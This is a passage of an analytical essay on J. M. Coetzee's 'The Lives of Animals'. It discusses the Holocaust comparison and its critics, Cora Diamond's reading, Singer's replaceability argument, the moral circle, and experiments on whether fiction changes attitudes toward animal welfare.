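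Stern's objection defeats one step in Costello's lecture. She quotes the phrases "They went like sheep to the slaughter" and "They died like animals", and says that, given such language, she hardly needs to prepare the ground for her comparison. But people who use these phrases assume that slaughter is acceptable for sheep, so she can't rely on their language to support the comparison. The objection also counts against her claim that the meat industry dwarfs the Third Reich, if she means to rank the two as wrongs. It doesn't affect what she says about willed ignorance, because that concerns the bystanders, who can behave alike in both cases even if the victims differ greatly.

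Costello does not answer Stern's letter. She reads it quickly, sighs, and asks, "Who is this man?" That afternoon she talks about Chicago. In the debate that follows, she says she would not fall over herself "to break bread" with a philosopher who doubts that a veal calf can miss its mother, just as Stern has refused to break bread with her.

### Comparing without equating

The daughter of Singer's fictional philosopher says that she would not equate what the Nazis did to his grandparents with what most people do to animals. He agrees, but says that "a comparison is not necessarily an equation". He mentions the Yiddish novelist Isaac Bashevis Singer, one of whose characters compares human behaviour towards animals with the Nazis' behaviour towards Jews. The philosopher takes the character to mean that both crimes rest on the principle that might is right, so that the strong may do as they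 please with anyone in their power, and not that the crimes are equally evil.

This version avoids Stern's objection, since two practices can share a principle without involving equal guilt. But it also assumes that people have no better justification for killing animals than their power to do it, and O'Hearne thinks they do. It does not justify everything Costello says, because her claim that one enterprise "dwarfs" the other goes beyond comparing them. Peter notices this and calls her view a more radical egalitarianism than he would defend.

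Garber points out that although many people call the Holocaust beyond analogy, analogies with it appear every day. Her example is the children's film *Babe*, which opens with men in long coats driving a sow into a truck under glaring lights. She also recalls that the president of an American humane society praised the novel *Black Beauty* as "the Uncle Tom's Cabin of the horse". He meant to raise the standing of horses, but she thinks the comparison could easily have offended black Americans. People have often degraded one another by comparing them to animals, so those whom the Nazis called vermin have particular reason to distrust even a well-meant comparison.

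Survivors and Jewish campaigners for animals have disagreed about the comparison. According to Little Village, an Iowa magazine, Alex Hershaft, a Holocaust survivor who has promoted veganism for decades, makes it himself. He sees the same arbitrary sorting in the Nazis' decree that the Christian lived and the Jew died as in modern societies' determining "that the dog lives and the pig dies". But he has reservations about how well the comparison persuades people.

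The philosopher David Sztybel went much further in a 2006 article, listing thirty-nine points of comparison and rejecting the charge that such a list trivialises the victims. Roberta Kalechofsky, who founded Jews for Animal Rights, objected to the comparison. She saw real connections between the two kinds of suffering, but argued that they belong to different histories and that comparing them obscures antisemitism. Because she doesn't believe that animals matter less, her objection is harder to dismiss than those that rest on that belief. A list of shared features, such as transport, confinement and killing, can be accurate and still leave out the fact that the Nazis targeted Jews out of hatred.

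### Cora Diamond's wounded animal

The American philosopher Cora Diamond thought that the Princeton respondents looked for Costello's argument and overlooked Costello herself. Diamond's reading fits the last scene best. In the car, Costello tells her son John that she moves easily among people, yet every day sees them with pieces of corpses they have bought for money. She compares this to visiting friends, admiring the lamp in their living room, and learning that the shade is made of the skin of young Polish-Jewish women. In the friends' bathroom, the soap wrapper reads "Treblinka – 100% human stearate". She is telling John how an ordinary house now looks to her, not trying to prove anything to him, and asking why she can't come to terms with it when everyone else can.

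Diamond's (2003) *The Difficulty of Reality and the Difficulty of Philosophy* begins with a Ted Hughes poem about a 1914 photograph of six smiling young men, all of whom were dead within six months. A child might ask why her dead grandfather is smiling in a picture, and her puzzle disappears when she learns that he was alive when it was taken. The poet knows this too, but he still cannot hold in his mind that the men are so alive and so dead. Diamond calls such an experience a difficulty of reality, in which something seems to resist a person's thinking it while other people see nothing puzzling.

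Costello is Diamond's second example. In the lecture, Costello describes herself as an animal exhibiting, and yet not exhibiting, a wound that she covers with her clothes but touches on in every word. Diamond takes this literally, and so counts her among the animals whose lives the title refers to. What people do to animals has wounded her, and so has knowing that hardly anyone else minds. She pictures this horror in images of the Holocaust, which isolate her further because she knows they will offend.

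Gutmann and Singer, by contrast, use the camps as a premise in an argument about how people should treat animals. Diamond calls this "deflection", a term she takes from the philosopher Stanley Cavell. Cavell's example is a person struck by the thought that someone may be suffering while nobody knows or cares. A philosopher turns this into the question of whether anyone can know that other minds exist. Another philosopher then proves that the question is confused, which moves the discussion a second step away from the original thought.

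In the same way, according to Diamond, Costello's respondents turn her horror into a problem about moral status, of the sort university departments know how to discuss. But Costello cannot accept the treatment of animals as an "issue" for debate, just as she could not accept Holocaust denial as one. Diamond adds that Singer and his opponents both look for some feature of animals that makes them count or not count. She thinks no such feature can relieve people of responsibility for how they respond. They have to find something they can live with, perhaps a bitter compromise, as Costello does by wearing leather shoes.

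When Coetzee described the book to Voiceless, he mentioned both Costello's state of soul and the treatment of animals, which gives some support to both sides. In her notes, Diamond gives argument a large role in moral thinking, including bringing such difficulties to people's attention. Without that concession, anyone could dismiss an objection to Costello by calling it a deflection.

### What other philosophers made of Diamond's reading

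*Philosophy and Animal Life* (2008) reprinted Diamond's essay with responses by Cavell and others, and Stephen Mulhall followed with a book, *The Wounded Animal* (2009). In a joint review of the two books, Gerald Bruns describes how the philosophers disagreed.

Cavell, who eats meat without compunction, denies that Costello knows any facts he doesn't. He calls her knowledge "inordinate", meaning that it affects her more strongly than knowledge of the same facts affects other people. He doubts that any human life can be entirely free of compromise, and suspects that a life beyond all reproach would no longer be human. This view is humane, but it excuses too much, because being unable to justify everything we do is no reason to keep doing a particular thing we could give up.

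John McDowell objects that Cavell does not do justice to Diamond, who had shed light on Cavell's own themes, particularly the horror of being unable to express oneself. When words fail Costello, she also loses her sense of belonging among other people. Her wound is the loss of language, which supposedly separates humans from animals.

Mulhall disagrees with those who think Costello is out of place in a philosophical discussion. He wants philosophers to accept detailed examples, like those in novels, as a form of moral thinking in themselves, and to rely less on thought experiments that leave out the details. If he is right, Costello's images belong to philosophy, and philosophers may also ask whether the images are good and her details are true.

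Diamond says in a note that she will not try to judge Costello's use of the Holocaust, which Stern objects to. She describes Stern as another person with raw nerves, and therefore as Costello's equal. She also cites Ruth Klüger, an Auschwitz survivor who defended the poet Sylvia Plath for expressing private despair through Holocaust imagery. Klüger thought that the fate of the Jews might haunt other people "out of human kinship". This answers part of Stern's letter, because a woman who cannot look at a bar of soap without thinking of Treblinka is not using the dead for easy effect.

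Diamond's reading does not answer the other objections. Norma says that sincerity has nothing to do with it, because "Mad people are sincere." A haunted person can still say something false or unjust about the dead, and Stern is haunted too, so being haunted cannot show whether he or Costello is right. On Stern's main point, Diamond shifts from whether the comparison is just to what it is like to be unable to stop making it. When she comes near his point, she partly agrees with him. She writes that Costello's vision of animals seems to "throw into shadow" the full horror of what people do to each other, as though nobody could keep both in view at once.

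### Posters, a court and a speech

Activists have been less hesitant to make the comparison. In *Animal Holocausts*, Buettner describes how people now compare a "vertiginous" variety of other sufferings to the Holocaust. In 2003 PETA launched "Holocaust on Your Plate", an exhibition that paired photographs of camp prisoners with photographs of farmed animals. When its German branch planned a similar poster campaign, three leaders of the Central Council of Jews in Germany, who had survived the Nazi period as children, obtained an injunction against it. In *PETA Deutschland v. Germany* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights held that the injunction did not violate PETA's freedom of expression. The court relied on Germany's history, so it did not decide that other countries must forbid such posters.

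Coetzee made the comparison in his own name in the speech he wrote for Voiceless, which the actor Hugo Weaving read at a Sydney gallery in February 2007. The speech repeats Costello's account of how powerful men in Germany adapted the methods of the Chicago stockyards to human beings, but it changes her moral claim. In the passage that PETA quotes, Coetzee recalls that when the world learned of the camps, people cried out that it was a terrible crime to treat human beings like cattle. He says they should instead have cried out at the treatment of human beings "like units in an industrial process", and then added that it is a crime to treat any living being that way.

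This is a better argument than Costello's. Coetzee no longer reverses the comparison "like cattle", so Stern's objection doesn't apply. Instead, he names one wrong that he says both kinds of victim suffer. But his description fits the meat industry better than it fits the Nazis' killing of Jews. The Nazis chose Jews because they were Jews, and also shot great numbers of them without any industrial process. Nor does his description cover a calf that a farmer raises in a field, knows by name and kills.

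## The animal at slaughter: what its life is worth and who counts morally

A farmer who raises a calf kindly and kills it quickly is a harder case for Costello than a factory farm. Nobody has tormented the calf, so anyone who objects has to say what is wrong with the killing itself. O'Hearne, Costello's opponent in the debate, thinks there is nothing wrong with it.

### O'Hearne on death, and Costello's answer

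O'Hearne builds on Costello's account of her terror at the thought of her own death. He thinks people fear death because their imagination fails when faced with it, and that animals cannot have this fear because they never try to comprehend extinction. An animal may struggle against dying, but he calls this "a revolt of the organism but not a revolt of the soul". He concludes that life matters less to animals than to people, that people may kill animals, and that only gratuitous cruelty is wrong. He supports humane slaughter, but thinks equating a butcher with an executioner is a grave mistake.

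Even if O'Hearne is right about fear, his conclusion does not follow. A man who dies in his sleep feels no terror, yet he loses the years he would have had. Babies do not understand death either. At the college dinner, a guest named Wunderlich points out that babies lack self-consciousness, yet people think killing a baby is worse than killing an adult. He calls the discussion of animal consciousness a smokescreen for protecting our own kind: "Thumbs up to human babies, thumbs down to veal calves." O'Hearne can answer that babies are potential persons, as he says fetuses are. But that answer does not cover a human being with a severe and permanent mental disability, and O'Hearne himself says that the cleverest apes perform no better than such a human being.

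Costello replies that nobody who has held an animal fighting for its life could say that life matters less to it than to us. The animal throws its whole being into the fight, "without reserve". She grants that it feels no intellectual horror, because its whole being is in its living flesh. If O'Hearne is still not convinced, she urges him to read the poets, or to walk beside a beast on its way down the chute. She had made a similar concession at dinner, when the dean said that animals live in a "vacuum of consciousness". She agreed that they seem to have no awareness of a self with a history, but asked why that should leave people free to kill them, a question O'Hearne never answers well.

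An animal's struggle is strong evidence that it wants to get away, but a poor measure of what its life is worth, since a fly at a window also struggles and a well-stunned steer does not. If killing were wrong only because the animal resists, a slaughterman could avoid the wrong by making sure the animal never noticed.

O'Hearne also argues that animals should not have rights that they "cannot claim or enforce or even understand". Costello replies with a story about the French writer Albert Camus, who as a boy in Algeria fetched a hen for his grandmother and watched her cut off its head over a bowl. Costello says that the hen's cry haunted him until he wrote an attack on the guillotine, which helped to end capital punishment in France. "Who is to say, then, that the hen did not speak?" she asks. But France went on killing hens after it stopped executing people, so an animal's death can move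 someone deeply without helping other animals.

Costello is most scornful of a philosopher whom Coetzee identifies in a footnote as Michael Leahy, author of *Against Liberation* (1991). By her account, Leahy asks whether a veal calf can strictly be said to miss its mother, when it may not understand what a mother or an absence is. On this view, she says, the calf would have to take a philosophy course before it could miss its mother. Her scorn is fair if Leahy means to show that the calf is not suffering, because a baby has no concept of absence either, yet it screams when its mother leaves. A philosopher may reserve the word "missing" for creatures with concepts, but he then needs another for the calf's distress. The same footnote lists Leahy's reasons for opposing a ban on slaughter: abattoir workers would lose their jobs, people would have to change their diet, and the countryside would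 be less attractive without its herds.

Costello adds that a philosopher who draws the line at knowing a subject from a predicate is much like one who draws it at skin colour. She is right about pain, since the capacity to feel it depends on neither grammar nor skin colour. But language does matter when it comes to killing, because a creature with language can make plans that its death would ruin.

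### Max, the pigs and the Kahlúa

Singer puts this difference at the centre of his reply. His principle is equal consideration of interests, which means that like interests count alike whatever the species. "Pain is pain," says his fictional Peter, but Peter does not think all animals have the same interests. His daughter Naomi used to wonder whether he would save her or Max, the dog, if the house caught fire. Peter tells Max that the dog would have had to fend for himself. Naomi wants a degree and then a job, so she is finishing a research project that stopped exciting her long ago. Peter is sure that Max does not think about next week. Naomi has more to lose, so Peter believes any stranger would have an objective reason to save her first.

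Naomi asks Peter whether he would have tossed a coin to choose between her and the dog when she was a baby, too young to think of the future. Peter says that of course he would have saved her, because he is her father. Any parent would say the same, but a stranger could not give that reason, and by Peter's own test would have little other reason to prefer the baby to the dog.

Naomi also suspects Peter of valuing certain abilities because humans have them, when Max has a much better nose. Peter replies that the more happy sniffing Max can do, the better, but asks what would be wrong with killing him painlessly and without warning. Naomi points out that people kill almost no animals this way. She is right, so the rest of Peter's argument does not justify the meat that most people buy, and he says he is not defending pork.

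When Naomi says that Max would lose everything, from his walks to his bone, Peter answers that a breeder could supply a puppy who would enjoy them just as much. Philosophers call this idea replaceability. It holds that someone who painlessly kills a happy animal with no sense of its future can make up for it by bringing an equally happy one into existence. Naomi finds the thought horrible. Peter says a family's grief is a side effect, and changes the example to happy pigs. If a farmer breeds a new pig for each one he kills, the amount of pig happiness in the world stays the same.

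Naomi says that Max looks forward to his walk. Even if he has no plans for next week, he has wants that his death would frustrate, and getting another dog would not make up for that. She bets that pigs have such wants too. Peter smiles triumphantly, because they now disagree only about what pigs and dogs are like. He grants that killing a self-aware pig might be quite a serious wrong, but says she has given no reason against painlessly killing and replacing chickens or fish, if they have no thought of the future.

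Peter's argument doesn't yet protect Max. If only the total counts, the next dog will also look forward to walks, and its satisfied wants will make up for Max's frustrated ones. To protect Max, Peter has to say that a wrong done to one dog remains a wrong however well another dog lives. He then needs a reason to treat a hen differently. She may have no idea of tomorrow, but she would have lived to see it, and her successor's pleasures don't benefit her. Peter can still deny that a creature loses a future it has never thought about, but most people believe that a newborn baby does lose such a future.

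In her seminar, Costello attacks a similar way of thinking among ecologists. She says they see each salmon as part of a great dance and disregard the ones that die as long as new salmon keep coming. People decide on this basis how many trout to catch, but claim no such power over one another. "Every living creature fights for its own, individual life," she objects. A salmon cannot reject a theory it does not understand, but she is right that replaceability leaves out the individual salmon in the net, which gains nothing when another takes its place.

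Peter's last argument is against Costello's claim that a bat and a human being are equally full of being. Naomi sees the point, reasoning that killing a bat takes away everything it has and killing a human being can't do more than that. Peter answers that he could pour the rest of the soymilk down the sink, or the bottle of Kahlúa, a liqueur that Naomi and her friends drink when her parents are out. Either way he would empty a container, but she would care more about the Kahlúa. He says the loss depends on what was inside, and that there is more to human existence than to a bat's.

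The analogy shows that two full things can differ in value, but in Peter's example Naomi sets the value of both drinks. A small child would rather keep the soymilk. A bat's life, if bats enjoy anything, is worth something to the bat, whereas neither drink is worth anything to itself. People who rank the bat's life below their own are also less impartial than Naomi, because their own lives are part of the comparison.

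Peter's argument about the fire is better because it relies on plans that Naomi made and cares about, so no outsider has to decide what they are worth. It gives a reason to save her before Max. But few people have to choose between a human life and an animal's when deciding what to eat, and an animal's life may be worth preserving even if it is worth less than a human's.

### Who belongs in the moral circle

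The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or society thinks count morally. Costello distrusts one way of widening it. She cites *The Great Ape Project* (1993), which Singer edited with the philosopher Paola Cavalieri, and describes people who want to give apes the rights that severely mentally disabled humans have, including rights to life, freedom from pain and equal protection before the law. They want apes to have these rights because apes seem to share human reason. Costello says that Red Peter, Kafka's educated ape, was not asking for the status of a defective human being. O'Hearne also dislikes the comparison, but he concludes that apes belong in a separate legal and ethical realm.

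An ape in a laboratory would be better off with an insulting right to life than with none. Costello has a stronger objection to the reason for granting apes this right. If they receive it because they resemble people, resemblance remains the test, and a hen fails it. Singer does not use that test for suffering, since he counts any creature that can feel pain. But his emphasis on self-awareness in judging killing gives hens and fish only a marginal claim to life.

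Doniger uses ancient India to show that resemblance between people and animals does not reliably protect either. The Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures, and the ritual texts that followed them often list five basic sacrificial animals: the bull, the horse, the goat, the ram and the human being. Later Hindus still grouped people with animals, but as creatures that nobody should sacrifice.

Costello argues that people exclude animals from moral concern because they conquered them, not because animals lack some quality. Her son John says that people despise the animals they eat because they don't fight back. She does not disagree, and says that people treat animals like prisoners of war. In her account, human beings won the war only a few hundred years ago, with guns, and only then could they feel compassion, though it is "very thinly spread". She describes herds as slaves whose work is to breed,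 and says people still hate rats, which have not surrendered. If she is right, proving that pigs are intelligent will do little to help them, because people did not exclude them for lacking intelligence.

In the Culture & Animals Foundation webinar, the literary scholar McKay described a book he is writing about "anthropofugal" fictions, whose characters reject the norms of human life, sometimes for the company of animals or an animal identity. He reads Costello as one of these characters. On this reading, she tries to leave the human community rather than asking for animals to be admitted to it. This explains her loneliness better than it explains how people should treat animals such as prawns.

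O'Hearne objects to widening the circle in the name of all humanity. He calls the idea that people owe it to animals, and not only to themselves, to treat animals with compassion "very recent, very Western, and even very Anglo-Saxon", so other cultures may be justified in resisting it. Costello concedes much of the history. Garber notes that the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals dates from 1866, a year after the amendment that abolished slavery, and that the same activists founded societies for both causes. Opposition to slavery was also fairly recent, so the recency of a moral idea is not a reason to reject it. Costello also mentions South American settlements where the first travellers found people and animals living together. Children, she says, see no line between themselves and animals until adults teach them one. She adds that those who industrialised the killing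 of animals should be foremost in atoning for it.

Doniger finds this reply too weak. She writes that after about the sixth century BCE most Hindus, Buddhists and Jains felt that people should not eat animals. But much of her evidence concerns fear and purity. In a story from about 900 BCE, a boy visits the world beyond death and sees men eating other men, some of whom scream aloud and others silently. His father explains that the eaters had once cooked animals, which cry out, or rice and barley, which scream silently. The boy can escape this fate by making an offering to the gods before he eats. *The Laws of Manu*, a Hindu legal text from the early centuries CE, says that people who kill animals without a religious purpose will die violently in later lives, but that "killing in a sacrifice is not killing".

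Doniger shows that the refusal to eat animals is neither recent nor Western. But she also says that compassion is seldom the main reason for vegetarianism in South Asia, and that Buddhists and Jains cared more about their own salvation. Her evidence therefore only partly refutes O'Hearne's narrower claim about what people owe to animals for the animals' own sake.

She thinks Western readers could adopt the concern with salvation in a secular form. Even if animals do not know that they are going to die, people do, and she says this makes it bad for people to kill them. She compares this to the argument that capital punishment corrupts the society that uses it. Her argument accepts O'Hearne's premise that only humans understand death, but uses it against him. The argument is incomplete, though, because a gardener also knows that a lettuce will die when it is cut, and that does not make cutting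 it bad. Knowing about the death can make killing an animal bad for the killer only if the animal has something to lose.

### Do stories change minds?

Costello sends O'Hearne to the poets because she thinks argument has failed. Psychologists have tested whether stories do better. *Literary Fiction Influences Attitudes Toward Animal Welfare* (Małecki, Pawłowski and Sorokowski, 2016) reports an experiment with 1,833 Polish readers who thought they were entering a quiz to win a crime novel. The novel's author, Marek Krajewski, had added a scene of people abusing a monkey at the researchers' request. About half the participants read it, and the others read a passage of similar length unrelated to animals. All of them then responded to 53 statements, seven of them about animal welfare.

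On a scale from 7 to 49, the readers of the monkey scene averaged 33.2 and the others 31.7. Which text people read accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in scores. The gap between pet owners and people without pets was more than twice as large. Małecki and colleagues acknowledge that, because participants responded right after reading, the scene may only have put animals at the front of their minds.

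Their questionnaire also bears on John's worry that campaigners need gorillas and pandas to win sympathy. Participants largely agreed that cheap food does not justify keeping animals in poor conditions, with an average score of 6.0 out of 7. Agreement that apes should have rights similar to human rights averaged only 2.6. Better conditions are a smaller demand than rights, but these readers cared about farm animals without needing the appeal of a species like the gorilla.

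*Human Minds and Animal Stories*, by Małecki, Sorokowski and two colleagues, describes a test of whether the effect lasts. Sixty-two high-school students read either the monkey story or a text about the Higgs boson, and answered questions a week later. The monkey story still made a difference, accounting for 7 per cent of the variation. That is more than in the first experiment, but with so few students the increase may be due to chance. *The effect of narratives on attitudes toward animal welfare and pro-social behaviour* (Petterson, Currie and colleagues, 2022) reports that another of Małecki's experiments found an effect after a week but none after two months. The story did not make its readers more willing to donate to an animal charity.

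Petterson and colleagues ran their own experiments in Britain and registered their predictions in advance. The results were mixed:

| Participants | What they read | Concern for animals | Willingness to donate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 363 | A milder version of the monkey story, a true story about a monkey, or facts about monkeys | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 121 | The monkey story or an unrelated true story | Higher after the monkey story | Higher after the monkey story |
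| 184 | A more violent monkey story or an unrelated true story | No benefit | No benefit |
| 290 | Fiction or a true story, about a monkey or a lizard | Higher after fiction, for either animal | No difference |

They concluded that such fiction has a "limited effect". The lizard result is encouraging for anyone who shares John's worry, because fiction raised concern whichever animal it described.

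None of these experiments used Coetzee's story, which differs from the texts they did use. Małecki and Sorokowski gave 89 students one of three versions of a text by the investigator Gail Eisnitz about the brutal treatment of horses. The most explicit version changed attitudes the most. Costello deliberately leaves out the horrors, and nobody in the story visits a slaughterhouse. Readers must respond instead to a woman who cannot stop thinking about what happens there.

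The philosopher Ward Jones, in *Elizabeth Costello and the Biography of the Moral Philosopher*, argues that this response can give readers a reason as well as a feeling. Someone who grows fond of the talking pig in the film *Babe* still has to ask whether real pigs are enough like him. Readers of Coetzee can skip that step because the animals Costello grieves for are real, even though she is invented. Jones finds her petty and bristly, but he respects her pain and her courage in speaking about it to a sceptical audience. He thinks a reader who shares this respect cannot consistently dismiss her view of animals and has some reason to look into it further. He doubts that the book alone would make anyone a vegetarian.

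This claim is modest, but perhaps still too strong. A good novelist could invent an equally brave and wounded matador who grieves over the end of bullfighting, and readers who respected him would have the same reason to examine his view. Respect for a character may be a reason to examine their view, but it doesn't settle whether the view is right.

Not every reader feels the respect. Alexandra Boehm, who teaches at the University of Erlangen, told the Culture & Animals Foundation webinar that she had expected her students to love the text as she did, but they rejected it as too polemical and said, "you can't use the Holocaust like that." She thinks they resisted the book because its ideas would change anyone who took them seriously. That may be true of some, but their stated reason is close to Stern's, and a reader can hold it without being afraid of change. Boehm also suggested that John's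 point of view makes it hard for readers to identify with Costello. McKay defended the comparison with the camps as "radical exaggeration", the overstatement of someone whom others have silenced.
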